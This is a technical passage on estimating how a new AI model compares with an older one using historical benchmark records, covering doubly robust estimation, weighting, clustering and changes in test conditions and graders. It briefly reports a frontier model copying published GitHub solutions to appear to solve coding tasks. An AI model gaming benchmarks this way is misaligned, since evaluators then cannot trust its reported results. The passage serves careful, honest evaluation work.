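Radiotherapy researchers already use this calculation. Meijerink, Penning de Vries and colleagues (2025) illustrate it in *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes*, using synthetic data based on a Dutch setting where photon therapy is the older treatment and proton therapy the newer one. They fit a logistic regression to 750 earlier photon patients to predict the risk of swallowing problems after six months, apply it to 93 later proton patients, and average the differences between the observed outcomes and those predicted under photon therapy.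 Some of the model's inputs are radiation doses, which depend on the treatment. They take these from a photon plan that doctors had drawn up for each patient before choosing protons, because the doses in the proton plan would describe the wrong treatment.

Meijerink and colleagues list five conditions that together make the estimate valid. Two are consistency and positivity (also called overlap). Two more are parts of comparability. Transportability means that patients with the same features would have the same risk under photons in both periods. Ignorability means that, given those features, the later patients chosen for protons would have had the same risk under photons as those not chosen. In an AI evaluation, the new model normally attempts every new item, so transportability is the main concern. It could fail in the radiotherapy example because dose planning improved. Later patients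 would have done better even with photons, so the old model would overestimate their risk under photons and therefore the benefit of protons.

The fifth condition, correct specification, requires that the analyst's statistical model be able to represent how the outcome depends on the features. It is needed because the analyst uses this model instead of the true pass rates. For instance, a straight line for age would be wrong if risk rose only after 70.

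The example also has 207 later patients who still received photons, so average calibration can be partially checked in them. The average difference between their observed and predicted outcomes should be close to zero. A clear gap would mean that some condition had failed, but a small one would not prove the proton estimate right, because the proton patients may differ from these 207. Meijerink and colleagues warn that AUROC alone cannot be used to tell whether the conditions hold. When patients are all very similar, AUROC can be near 0.5 even if every condition is met.

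### Why a close fit is not enough

An outcome model can fit the old items well and still mispredict the score on the new ones. Many flexible models use regularisation, a penalty that pulls predictions towards the average so that they fit less of the noise in the data. Suppose that in the invented example regularisation moves the predictions from 80% to 78% for easy items and from 30% to 38% for hard ones. The average prediction for the old set is still 70%, and the mean squared error is less than 1% higher than with the true rates. But the new set has far more hard items, so the older model's predicted score on it rises from 42.5% to 48%, and the plug-in estimate falls from 17.5 points to 12.

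If we treat these predictions as exact, the 95% confidence interval is 7.5 to 16.5. It misses the true value of 17.5 because it allows for chance variation in the new model's scores but not for error in the outcome model.

More data may not solve this. The width of the interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many new items would halve it. For the interval to remain valid, the outcome model's error must shrink faster than 1/√n. Bertolini and colleagues write this condition as

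‖μ̂ − μ‖ = o(n^(−1/2)),

where the left side is the root-mean-square difference between predicted and true expected scores. The right side means that this difference becomes negligible compared with 1/√n as n grows. Positive and negative errors may cancel in the average, but nothing in the plug-in estimate makes them do so.

Machine learning models often improve more slowly than this. If the error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of training items, four times as many old items reduce it by only 29%. In the example, the bias would fall from 5.5 points to 3.9, but the margin on the interval would fall from 4.5 points to about 2.2, so the interval would be even less reliable. Bertolini and colleagues point out that at this rate the number of training items must be much larger than n², which for 400 new items means far more than 160,000 old ones. The doubly robust correction makes this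 requirement much easier to meet.

A correctly specified logistic regression with a few features does not have this slow rate, but its coefficients are still uncertain. If the easy and hard pass rates in the example are estimates from the 1,000 old items, the margin around 17.5 points should be about 6.6 points instead of 4.5. An analyst can account for this uncertainty by bootstrapping: repeatedly resampling both sets of items, refitting the outcome model and recalculating the estimate. This requires the old item-level scores. Meijerink and colleagues consider it an advantage that a fitted model can be shared without patient records, but acknowledge that confidence intervals are then difficult to calculate. If a developer published a predictor of its old model's scores but withheld the scores, outsiders would have the same difficulty and could not calculate the doubly robust correction.

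### Training data and historical data

The doubly robust estimator uses some of the old data to train the outcome model and some to supply the prediction errors for the correction. Bertolini and colleagues call the first the training data and the second the historical control data, and set different standards for them. The training data can be broad, as long as they help the outcome model predict well on both the old and the new items. For an AI evaluation, they might include other models' results, which help to estimate item difficulty. The historical control data must be the older model's own scores, with comparable items and grading, and must cover the kinds of item in the new set.

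With only 1,000 old items, an evaluator will probably want to use all of them both to fit the prediction model and to estimate the correction. But a prediction model's errors are usually smaller on the items used to fit it than on other items. In the extreme case, a model that memorised all 1,000 scores would have no errors on the old items, so the correction would be zero however bad its predictions for the new items were.

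Cross-fitting avoids this problem. The evaluator divides the old items into five groups of 200, fits the outcome model to four groups, and uses it to predict scores for the fifth. Repeating this for each group gives every old item a prediction from a model that was not fitted to it. For the new items, the evaluator can average the predictions of the five models. Variants of the same task should stay in the same group, because a model fitted to one variant has effectively been fitted to the others.

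The analyst should also choose the method before seeing the new model's scores. In the example, two outcome models that fit the old data about equally well gave leads of 17.5 and 12 points, so an analyst who chose between them afterwards could pick the preferred result. For single-arm trials, Bertolini and colleagues recommend specifying the estimator, the features, the treatment of missing data and the search for model settings in advance, and fixing the outcome model itself where feasible. Fixing the outcome model early is easy in an AI evaluation because it needs only the old scores and the items' features. The evaluator can archive the code and the older model's predicted scores on all 400 new items before the new model attempts any of them.

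## Weighting the old items and correcting the prediction

In the invented example, regularisation made the outcome model's predictions 8 points too high for hard items and 2 points too low for easy ones. We can measure these errors because the old records contain the older model's actual scores. The doubly robust estimator weights the old items to match the new set's mix of hard and easy items, averages the errors using those weights, and uses the result to correct the plug-in estimate.

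### Weights from the propensity score

The propensity score e(x) is the probability that an item with features x belongs to the new evaluation and not to the historical one. In the example, the two sets together contain 900 easy items, of which 100 are new, so e = 1/9 for an easy item. Of the 500 hard items, 300 are new, so e = 0.6. The weight turns this probability into odds:

w(x) = e(x) / (1 − e(x)).

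This gives each easy item a weight of 0.125 and each hard item a weight of 1.5. The 800 old easy items now count as 100 items and the 200 old hard items count as 300, which matches the mix of the new set.

The same thing works for any set of features because of Bayes' rule. If n₁ is the number of new items and n₀ the number of old ones, then

P(x | new) / P(x | old) = (n₀ / n₁) × w(x).

The left side is the share of new items that are of kind x divided by the share of old items that are. Hard items make up 75% of the new set and 20% of the old set, so the ratio is 3.75, which equals (1,000 / 400) × 1.5. We can therefore estimate the average of any quantity over the new items by multiplying its value for each old item by that item's weight, adding up the results, and dividing by n₁.

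With many features, the analyst pools the 1,400 items and fits a classifier, usually a logistic regression, to predict which set each item came from. The fit doesn't use the models' scores, so the analyst can finish it before the new model attempts any items. The predicted probability, called the propensity score, only describes how the two mixes of items differ, because nobody assigned the items to sets at random. In a trial, it may make sense to think of it as a patient's chance of ending up in one group or the other.

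The weights are easy to check, because each feature should have about the same average in the weighted old set as in the new one. Bertolini and colleagues give the usual rule of thumb that a feature is well balanced if the two averages differ by less than 0.1 standard deviations and strongly imbalanced if they differ by more than 0.25. This check cannot detect imbalance in features that nobody recorded.

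Logistic regression does not guarantee good balance, even when the model is right. An alternative called entropy balancing chooses the most even set of weights that makes the chosen averages match exactly. *Doubly robust augmented weighting estimators* compares the two on synthetic lung cancer data, weighting 500 patients with an average age of 59.85 to resemble a group with an average age of 50.06. Logistic weights brought the average to 49.53 and entropy balancing to exactly 50.06. But entropy balancing matches only the averages the analyst chooses, so matching the share of hard items and the share of long items does not ensure the right share of items that are both.

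Weights are harder to estimate when the features come from the text of the items. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* turns each conversation into 15 numbers with an embedding model and then compares two ways of finding the weights. The classical way estimates probabilities first and divides them, so a small error in a small denominator becomes a large error in the weight. The other way learns the weight function β directly by minimising what its developers call a Riesz loss. For the weights used here, this would be

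Σ_old β(x)² − 2 Σ_new β(x).

In the invented example, the easy items contribute 800β² − 200β, which is lowest at β = 0.125, and the hard items contribute 200β² − 600β, which is lowest at β = 1.5. These match the weights we already have. With real text, the two methods can give very different results. On a set of conversations that people had rated for harm, the 95% intervals from the classical version contained the true average only 32% of the time, compared with 86% for the version with directly learned weights. Since 86% is still below 95%, an evaluator with a few good hand-recorded features may prefer to use those instead of the long list of numbers from an embedding.

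### The corrected estimate

The doubly robust estimator, also called augmented inverse probability weighting or AIPW, is

τ̂ = (1/n₁) Σ_new [Yᵢ − μ̂(Xᵢ)] − (1/n₁) Σ_old w(Xⱼ) [Yⱼ − μ̂(Xⱼ)].

The first term is the plug-in estimate. The second is the outcome model's average error (actual score minus prediction) on the old items, weighted to the new mix. For the regularised model, the errors are +2 points on easy items and −8 on hard ones, so the second term is (100 × 2 − 300 × 8) / 400 = −5.5 points. Subtracting this from the plug-in estimate of 12 gives 17.5, the right answer.

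The method can correct for much worse predictions than these. Suppose the outcome model ignores difficulty and predicts 70%, the older model's average on the old set, for every item. The weighted error is then (100 × 10 − 300 × 40) / 400 = −27.5 points, and the predicted baseline falls from 70% to 42.5%. The table shows the results for other combinations. "Equal weights" means that every old item has a weight of 0.4, which preserves the old set's mix of items and makes the weights sum to 400.

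| Invented data: outcome model | Weights (easy, hard) | Predicted baseline | Correction | Corrected baseline | New model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong: 70% for all | Right: 0.125, 1.5 | 70% | −27.5 | 42.5% | 17.5 |
| Right: 80%, 30% | Wrong: 0.4, 0.4 | 42.5% | 0 | 42.5% | 17.5 |
| Wrong: 70% for all | Wrong: 0.4, 0.4 | 70% | 0 | 70% | −10 |
| Slightly wrong: 78%, 38% | Slightly wrong: 0.2, 1.2 | 48% | −4 | 44% | 16 |

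In the second row, the outcome model's errors average zero within each kind of item, so the correction is zero whatever the weights are. In the third row, the errors are +10 on easy items and −40 on hard ones, which average zero in the old mix. Equal weights leave that mix unchanged, so the correction is again zero and the estimator returns the misleading raw comparison, with the new model 10 points behind.

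The last row is closest to real work, where neither model is exactly right. The plug-in estimate of the baseline is 5.5 points too high. Weighting the old scores without an outcome model gives (160 × 80% + 240 × 30%) / 400 = 50%, which is 7.5 points too high. The combined estimate is off by 1.5 points.

This calculation can be used outside medicine. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) also combines a ratio of distributions with a predicted outcome, to estimate a language model's average loss on data distributed differently from the data on which its loss was observed.

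### Why the two errors multiply

The 1.5 points in the last row come from a general formula. Let μ be the older model's true expected score on each kind of item, w the right weights, and μ̂ and ŵ the estimates. Assume the three conditions for a valid comparison: consistency, overlap and comparability. With very large samples:

1. The corrected baseline is the new-item average of μ̂ plus the weighted average of the errors μ − μ̂ on the old items, using the weights ŵ.
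2. Summing over old items with the right weights w gives an average over new items. Summing with ŵ instead therefore gives the new-item average of (ŵ/w)(μ − μ̂).
3. The true baseline is the new-item average of μ. Subtracting it leaves E[(μ̂ − μ)(1 − ŵ/w) | new].

Since the baseline enters the effect with a minus sign,

error of τ̂ = E[ (μ̂ − μ) × (ŵ − w)/w | new ].

This is the outcome model's error times the relative error of the weight, averaged over the new items. It is zero if either error is zero on every item, which is why the method is called "doubly robust". In the last row of the table, the outcome model is 2 points too low on easy items, whose weight is 60% too high, and 8 points too high on hard items, whose weight is 20% too low. The average is 0.25 × (−2 × 0.6) + 0.75 × (8 × −0.2) = −1.5 points.

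*Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (Zeng, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding result for a single evaluation with some human ratings missing. The researchers also simulated the four cases with a true average of 5. They made a model wrong by fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. With 10,000 observations, the doubly robust estimator's mean squared error was about 0.06 when at least one model was right. When both were wrong, it was 2.58, worse than the 2.06 from the outcome model alone.

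The formula shows that the correction can do harm. If an estimated weight is more than twice what it should be, the correction for that kind of item overshoots by more than the original error. The overall effect depends on how the errors for different kinds of item combine. In the simulations in *Doubly robust augmented weighting estimators*, the damage was slight. With 1,000 patients, a true effect of about 1.2 on the log-odds scale and both models wrong, the bias was 0.51 for the plug-in, 0.78 for weighting alone, and 0.54 for the doubly robust estimator with logistic weights or 0.48 with entropy balancing. All of these biases are large, and adding a weighting model to the plug-in changed its bias little.

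The outcome model and the weighting model can both be wrong for the same reason, because the same analyst usually builds them from the same list of features. If the list omits whether an item needs a web browser, neither model can account for it, and if that feature affects scores and differs between the sets, comparability fails. Double robustness protects against choosing the wrong formula for the recorded features, but not against a missing feature.

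### How accurate the models have to be

Real models are never exactly right, so we need to know how small their errors have to be. The bias is the average product of the errors in the outcome model and the weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it can be no larger than the product of their root-mean-square errors. If the outcome model is typically off by 10 points and the weights by 10%, the bias is at most 1 point. The plug-in estimate with the same outcome model could be off by as much as 10 points.

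For the usual confidence interval to be valid, the plug-in estimate needs the outcome model's error alone to shrink faster than 1/√n. The condition for AIPW is weaker:

‖μ̂ − μ‖ · ‖ê − e‖ = o(n^(−1/2)),

where the left side is the product of the two models' root-mean-square errors. (Using e in place of w makes no difference here as long as no propensity score is close to 1.) It is enough for each error to shrink slightly faster than n^(−1/4). At exactly that rate, four times as much data would halve the product, which only keeps pace with the interval.

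*Semiparametric doubly robust targeted double machine learning* (Kennedy, 2022) explains why the correction helps. With an ordinary plug-in estimator, estimating a single average is about as hard as estimating the entire outcome model. The correction removes the largest part of the error and leaves only the product of the errors in the weights and the outcome model. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016), which did much to bring this approach to machine learning, makes the same point.

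Both works also split the sample. The propensity model needs cross-fitting, as the outcome model does, because a very flexible classifier could memorise which set each item came from. It would then give every old item a propensity score of zero, and so a weight of zero, which would remove the correction. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* refits both models for each fold, calculates the estimate with the held-out old items, and averages the results across folds.

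Double robustness applies more to the estimate than to its confidence interval. If only one of the two statistical models is right, the estimate still approaches the truth as the data grow, but Kennedy points out that with flexible machine learning models it may do so more slowly than 1/√n, and the usual interval is then too narrow. The problem is milder for simple models with a fixed number of coefficients, because bootstrapping can account for their errors if the analyst refits both models in each resample. *Doubly robust augmented weighting estimators* used this kind of bootstrap with logistic regressions. With 1,000 patients and at least one model right, its 95% intervals contained the truth between 93.5% and 94.7% of the time. With both models wrong, coverage for the version with logistic weights fell from 77% with 200 patients to 18% with 1,000, because the intervals narrowed around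 the wrong value.

AIPW is also statistically efficient. If both models are correct and their estimates converge fast enough with more data, no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance in large samples unless it makes further assumptions. In the invented example, where the only feature is the easy or hard label, the plug-in, the weighted average and AIPW all give the same estimate with the same uncertainty when they use the observed pass rates and proportions. In that case, AIPW protects the evaluator if one of the models is wrong, but it adds no precision.

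### How much the old records are worth

Weighting has a cost in precision. In the example, the 200 old hard items carry three quarters of the total weight, so the estimate depends mostly on them. The effective sample size expresses this as the number of equally weighted items that would give the same precision, if all scores were equally noisy:

n_eff = n₁² / Σ_old w(Xⱼ)².

The effective sample size here is 400² / (800 × 0.125² + 200 × 1.5²) = 160,000 / 462.5, or about 346, which is about 35% of the 1,000 records. Bertolini and colleagues found similar ratios, about 0.2 to 0.6, in their two medical case studies.

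They also prove that adding old records never reduces the effective sample size if the overlap condition holds, but the gain depends heavily on which records are added. Another 200 easy items would raise the effective sample size from 346 to 348, whereas another 200 hard items would raise it to 674. An evaluator who has to pay to recover or clean old logs should therefore start with the kinds of item that are common in the new set and rare in the old one. For planning before the new items exist, Bertolini and colleagues give a rough formula based on how much each feature's frequency differs between the two sets. In this example, the formula would have given a factor of 0.20 instead of 0.35, and they recommend calculating the factor from estimated weights where possible.

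The standard error comes from the same pieces as the estimate:

variance of τ̂ ≈ (1/n₁²) { Σ_new [Yᵢ − μ̂(Xᵢ) − τ̂]² + Σ_old w(Xⱼ)² [Yⱼ − μ̂(Xⱼ)]² }.

For a pass/fail score with pass rate p, the variance is p(1 − p). With the right models:

- The 400 new items contribute about 84.75. Nearly all of this is chance variation in the new model's scores, and a little comes from its lead being larger on hard items than on easy ones.
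- The 800 old easy items contribute 800 × 0.125² × 0.16 = 2.
- The 200 old hard items contribute 200 × 1.5² × 0.21 = 94.5.

The total is 181.25, and its square root divided by 400 gives a standard error of 3.4 points. The 95% interval for the new model's lead runs from 10.9 to 24.1 points. More than half of the variance comes from the 200 old hard items, so adding new items alone would not narrow the interval much.

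Bertolini and colleagues derive a variance of this kind and then simplify it for calculating sample sizes to

κ² (1/n₁ + 1/n_eff),

where κ² is the variance left in the scores once we know an item's features. The shortcut requires the same κ² for every kind of item and for both treatments, and the same treatment effect everywhere. Pass/fail scores violate this because their variance depends on the pass rate. In the example it is 0.16 for the older model on easy items, 0.21 for the older model on hard items, and 0.25 for the new model on hard items. Using the average for the old records, 0.17, would give a standard error of 3.0 points instead of 3.4. The error arises because easy items dominate that average, although almost all of the old records' contribution to the variance comes from the hard ones. Bertolini and colleagues acknowledge that they focus on continuous outcomes and that yes/no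 outcomes need care in calculating the variance. For pass/fail items it is simple enough to use the full formula.

### Rare safety failures

These intervals work reasonably well when the older model's passes and failures are both common. But safety tests often measure very rare events, and then the weighted rate can depend on one or two runs.

In a separate invented safety test with the same mix of items as before, the older model failed 3 times in 1,000 old runs, once on an easy item and twice on hard ones. Its raw failure rate is 0.3%, but weighting to the new mix gives (1 × 0.125 + 2 × 1.5) / 400 = 0.78%. With one more failure on a hard item, the weighted rate would be 1.16%, and with one fewer it would be 0.41%. A single hard-item failure therefore moves the baseline by almost 0.4 percentage points, more than the entire raw failure rate.

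The standard error of the 0.78% is about 0.53 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval would run from −0.3% to 1.8%, which includes impossible negative failure rates. An exact interval for 2 failures in 200 hard runs goes from about 0.1% to 3.6%. If we keep the easy failure rate fixed, the baseline on the new mix could be between about 0.1% and 2.7%. Even if the new model had no failures on its 400 items, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.75% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval), so the data would not establish that it is safer.

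The outcome model cannot help much here because three failures are too few to learn which features make failure more likely. A flexible model would mostly fit the peculiarities of those three cases. It would be even more dangerous if the older model had never failed on the 200 hard items. The weighted rate and its calculated standard error would then both be close to zero, and the baseline would look almost certain when the records were merely too small to contain a failure. An evaluator should report the number of failures behind each weighted rate and those failures' weights.

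AIPW adds a correction to an average of predictions, and the sum can fall below 0% or above 100%. Targeted maximum likelihood estimation (TMLE), a related method, avoids this by adjusting the predictions themselves. In one version, the analyst converts each prediction to log-odds and adds the same constant to all of them, chosen so that the weighted errors on the old items sum to zero. The baseline is the average of the adjusted predictions over the new items. Each adjusted prediction is still a probability, so the baseline stays between 0% and 100%. For the outcome model that predicted 70% for everything, the adjustment moves every prediction to 42.5%, the same baseline that AIPW gives. Kennedy notes that the two methods are equivalent in large samples and that staying within the possible range is an argument for TMLE in small ones. However, TMLE cannot supply the failures that the old records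 lack, and it leaves the uncertainty as large as before.

### Repeated attempts and related tasks

The standard error of 3.4 points also assumes that each item provides separate information, but repeated attempts at a task and variants of it do not. For instance, if the older model misunderstands a template, it may fail every task built from that template.

The remedy is to treat related runs as a cluster. Define each item's contribution to the estimate as

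- cᵢ = [Yᵢ − μ̂(Xᵢ) − τ̂] / n₁ for a new item, and
- cᵢ = −w(Xᵢ) [Yᵢ − μ̂(Xᵢ)] / n₁ for an old one.

The ordinary variance squares each run's contribution and adds the squares. The cluster-robust variance adds the contributions within each cluster, then squares those totals and adds them. If runs in the same cluster tend to err in the same direction, their contributions accumulate before squaring, and the cluster-robust variance is larger than the ordinary one.

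Suppose the 200 old hard items in the invented example are 40 tasks with five variants each, and the older model always gets the same result on all five. The hard items then contribute five times as much to the variance. The standard error rises from 3.4 to 5.9 points, and the interval widens from 10.9–24.1 to 5.9–29.1. Zeng and colleagues show that perfectly correlated observations within a cluster count as a single observation. The loss of precision is smaller when the correlation is weaker, and their estimator's precision adapts to the actual amount of correlation. Evaluators can therefore keep the extra variants, provided they don't count each one as new evidence.

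Zeng and colleagues tested this on 81,937 messages from 9,808 conversations with an AI assistant, which people had annotated for quality, creativity, humour and toxicity. They knew the true averages because they started with all the annotations and then deleted some. The doubly robust estimates were closer to the truth than averages of the remaining annotations. For humour, the interval that treated messages as independent missed the true average, but the cluster-robust interval contained it. In their simulations with 10,000 observations, only the cluster-robust intervals reached 95% coverage.

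Their setting differs from a comparison with old records because the missing scores belong to the same population as the observed ones. They mention a different target population, such as another language model's outputs with no human ratings, as future work. The idea of adding within clusters before squaring still applies to old records, but the theory requires many clusters with none dominating. A historical archive could meet this requirement before weighting but not after. If most of the weight falls on ten task families, the evaluator has roughly ten pieces of evidence, and a variance calculated from ten clusters is unreliable.

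If the new evaluation contains new variants of old tasks, all variants of a task belong in one cluster, even though they come from both sets. New and old items contribute with opposite signs, so the effect of a task that is unexpectedly difficult for both models partly cancels out, which can make the comparison more precise. The analyst can average repeated attempts at an item first or keep them separate and cluster them. Both methods give the same result when every item has the same number of attempts. Bootstrapping also works if the analyst resamples whole clusters.

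### Choosing an estimator

The main alternatives differ in what they use from the old records and in what must be correct for them to work. All five methods need the three conditions, and the table lists what each one requires in addition.

| Method | Estimate of the older model's score on the new items | What has to be right | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Average score of the old items most similar to each new item | The measure of similarity, and the matches have to be close | Discards old items that match nothing; imperfect matches cause bias |
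| Weighting alone | Weighted average of the old scores | The weights | A few heavily weighted items can decide the result |
| Plug-in | Average prediction for the new items | The outcome model, with a very small error | Nothing corrects a wrong prediction |
| AIPW | Average prediction plus the weighted errors on the old items | Either model for the estimate; for a standard interval, a small product of errors | Can leave the possible range; unstable with extreme weights |
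| TMLE | Average of predictions adjusted until the weighted errors sum to zero | Same as AIPW | More complicated; also unstable with extreme weights |

Matching is the easiest method to explain, but it suits the invented example badly. There are 300 new hard items and only 200 old hard items, so matching each new item to a different old one would leave at least 100 new items unmatched. The analyst would have to use some old items repeatedly or drop the unmatched items, in which case the comparison would no longer cover the full new set. At least 700 of the 800 old easy items would also go unused.

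If the outcome model is right, the plug-in is usually the most precise. *Doubly robust augmented weighting estimators* reports simulations with 1,000 patients. When both models were right, the standard deviation of the estimates was 0.150 for the plug-in, 0.175 for AIPW and 0.205 for weighting alone. When only the outcome model was wrong, the plug-in had a bias of 0.075 and AIPW 0.016. When only the weights were wrong, weighting alone had a bias of 0.118 and AIPW 0.007. AIPW was less precise than the plug-in, but when one model was wrong, it had much less bias than the method that relied on that model. Bertolini and colleagues report a similar pattern in reanalyses of real trials, though their differences in bias could have been due to chance.

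When a few old items get extreme weights because they must represent a large part of the new set, the correction may add more error through noise than it removes by reducing bias. The plug-in estimate can then be the better choice, provided there is good evidence for its predictions. If some kinds of new item have no old counterpart, there are no errors to weight, and the estimate for those items depends entirely on extrapolation.

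AIPW is a sensible main analysis when the old item-level scores exist and the weights are moderate. Reporting the plug-in and weighting-alone estimates beside it takes almost no extra work and can reveal a problem. With the outcome model that predicted 70% for every item, the plug-in estimate puts the new model 10 points behind, while weighting alone puts it 17.5 points ahead, so the outcome model, the weighting model or both must be badly wrong. Agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence that they are right, because all the methods use the same old scores and recorded features. If the old grader was stricter than the new one, all three estimates will share the resulting error.

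## When the test conditions have changed

So far the invented example has assumed that the older model would score the same today as in the old records. Suppose the evaluator has since changed the tools available to the model, in a way that would raise the older model's pass rate by 4 points on easy items and 12 on hard ones. It would now pass 84% of easy items and 42% of hard ones. Its pass rate on the new mix would rise from 42.5% to 52.5%, so the new model's true lead is 7.5 points. The doubly robust estimator still gives a lead of 17.5 points, with a 95% interval of 10.9 to 24.1 that excludes the true lead.

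This happens even if both parts of the estimator are perfect. The outcome model predicts 80% and 30%, which is exactly how the older model performed under the old conditions, and the weights reproduce the new mix. The correction only compares these predictions with old scores, so it is zero.

More generally, let d(x) be the amount by which today's conditions would change the older model's expected score on items with features x. The consistency condition assumed that d averages zero over the new items. If it does not, then even with both parts right,

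error of τ̂ = E[d(X) | new].

In the example, this is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 12 = 10 points. With four times as many old and new items, the interval would narrow to 14.2–20.8, and its lower end would be further from the true value of 7.5.

Recording the set-up as one more feature would make overlap fail, because every new run has the new set-up and no old run does. Every old item would get a weight of zero, and the outcome model would have no data on how the older model performs with the new tools. If the evaluator leaves the set-up out, comparability fails instead, because items with the same recorded features no longer have the same expected score. The evaluator therefore needs information about d, either from any old runs that happened to use today's set-up or from outside the older model's records.

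### Tools, budgets and prompts

A ten-point shift is large but plausible. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro, a set of long software tasks, with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. It also cites differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, and of nearly 48 points on one public leaderboard.

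Some of the largest figures probably reflect faulty connections between a scaffold and a benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. Smaller differences may be noise. In the 60,000 agent runs collected for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus), the score from a single pass through the tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points even though nothing had changed.

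Liu and Han therefore ran seven models in three scaffolds and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On 445 ordinary tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of about 13% of tasks, and so did running the same scaffold again. But one scaffold, OpenCode, trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the ordinary tasks, and led one of them by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest. Its deficit with Qwen was associated with responses that OpenCode did not continue after they hit an output limit.

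*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which repairs the same benchmark, found a similar pattern. The gap between the best and worst of three scaffolds was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Changing the scaffold may therefore typically matter little, but an evaluator who cannot run the older model doesn't know whether that model is a typical case. The effect also depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similarly different scaffolds rank the same models, with 1 meaning full agreement. Its estimates range from 0.15, with a very wide interval, on a set of web-browsing tasks to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard.

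Internet access can inflate old scores. Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it appeared to solve. When they blocked the site, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks. If an older model had open access and the new one does not, d is negative, and the comparison understates the new model's lead.

Limits on time and computing power also affect scores. According to Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, differed by 6 points between the most and least generous hardware settings. Terminal-Bench's developers have since recalibrated the time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts than 3.0. An older model may therefore have failed tasks on version 3.0 that it would have finished under the new limits.

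The rule for scoring timeouts can affect a model's score as much as the time limit does. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes per task and graded whatever the agent had written by then. Of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 642 runs, 78 reached the limit, and 65 of those still passed. Counting every timeout as a failure would have lowered its score by about 10 percentage points, with no change in the model or its tools.

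Evaluators can sometimes undo a change of budget by using the new model's logs. If the old limit was one million tokens and the new one is ten million, they can rescore the new model, counting a run as a success only if it finished within one million tokens. If the older model had one attempt per item, they can count only the new model's first attempt. The comparison then applies to the old budget. This is only approximate if the agents are told their budget, because a smaller budget may change how an agent works from the start.

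There is less evidence on prompts. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test on τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated retail customers. Changing only the agent strategy, such as whether the prompt includes worked examples, moved GPT-4o's success rate by up to 27 points. But there were only 15 tasks per combination, and the noise from a single trial was about 13 points. Adding examples also affected two Claude models unequally, tripling the gap between them.

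Some test conditions are hard to record. Epoch AI publishes Terminal-Bench scores for combinations of model and agent software because the software affects performance. It also notes that some agents adjust a model's reasoning effort in ways an evaluator cannot see or correct.

### Graders

Changing the grader can change the score even when the model behaves the same way. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. Some tests are so strict that they reject correct solutions, while others are weak enough to pass incomplete ones. Repairing the strict tests raises scores and repairing the weak ones lowers them, so the sign of d depends on which kind is more common among the items.

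The effect of a repair also depends on the model. In Dan and colleagues' audit, the old checking software could not run its hidden tests if a solution had edited a supporting file that the tests also edited. On one task, every correct solution had to edit such a file. The fault caused a total of 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 to fail, and none failed this way after the repair. A weaker model that could not solve these tasks would have failed under either version. If the older model is much weaker than the models used to measure the effect of a repair, that measurement could considerably overstate the older model's d.

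Replacing human graders with AI ones may also change the scores. Of 286 suspect tasks examined in OpenAI's audit, human engineers found 249 to be broken, while a review led by AI agents found 200. These judgements were about tasks rather than models' answers, but a gap that large between graders would matter in most comparisons of models.

Changes in graders are especially troublesome in safety tests. Suppose two models behave identically, each giving usable help with 3% of dangerous requests and vague, partial help with another 3%. The old grader counted both as failures, but the new one counts only usable help, so the older model has a recorded failure rate of 6% and the new model has one of 3%. Even with perfect outcome and weighting models, the doubly robust estimate would be that failures have halved. A developer could put that figure in a safety case, a structured argument that a system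 is safe enough to deploy, even though the new model is no safer than the old one.

The evaluator can avoid this error if they kept the older model's responses. Regrading them with today's grader removes the grader's contribution to d and doesn't require running the older model again. If the graders are people, they can score a shuffled mixture of old and new responses without knowing which model produced each one. Regrading is impossible if only the scores survive, which is a good reason to archive full transcripts.

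### What platform trials learned about earlier controls

Medical statisticians have studied changing conditions in platform trials, which test several treatments against a shared control group and let treatments join or leave during the trial. For a treatment that joins late, the concurrent controls are the control patients enrolled during the same period as its own patients, and the non-concurrent controls are those enrolled earlier. Using both groups gives more data, but standard care, the mix of patients or the way doctors assess outcomes may have changed in the meantime. Such changes are called time trends.

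Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2021), in *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls*, analyse a trial with two periods. The control and treatment 1 are present in both, and treatment 2 joins in the second. They fit a regression with an effect for each treatment and a common step between the periods. For continuous outcomes, its estimate of the control response in the second period is

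(1 − ρ) C₂ + ρ [C₁ + (T₂ − T₁)].

Here C₁ and C₂ are the control group's average outcomes in the two periods, T₁ and T₂ are the averages for treatment 1, and ρ is the weight on the earlier controls. The term in square brackets is the earlier control average adjusted by the change in treatment 1's average. In one of their designs, including this term reduced the variance of the estimated control response by 25%. An AI evaluator with no fresh runs of the older model has no C₂, so ρ is 1 and the estimate depends entirely on the bracketed term.

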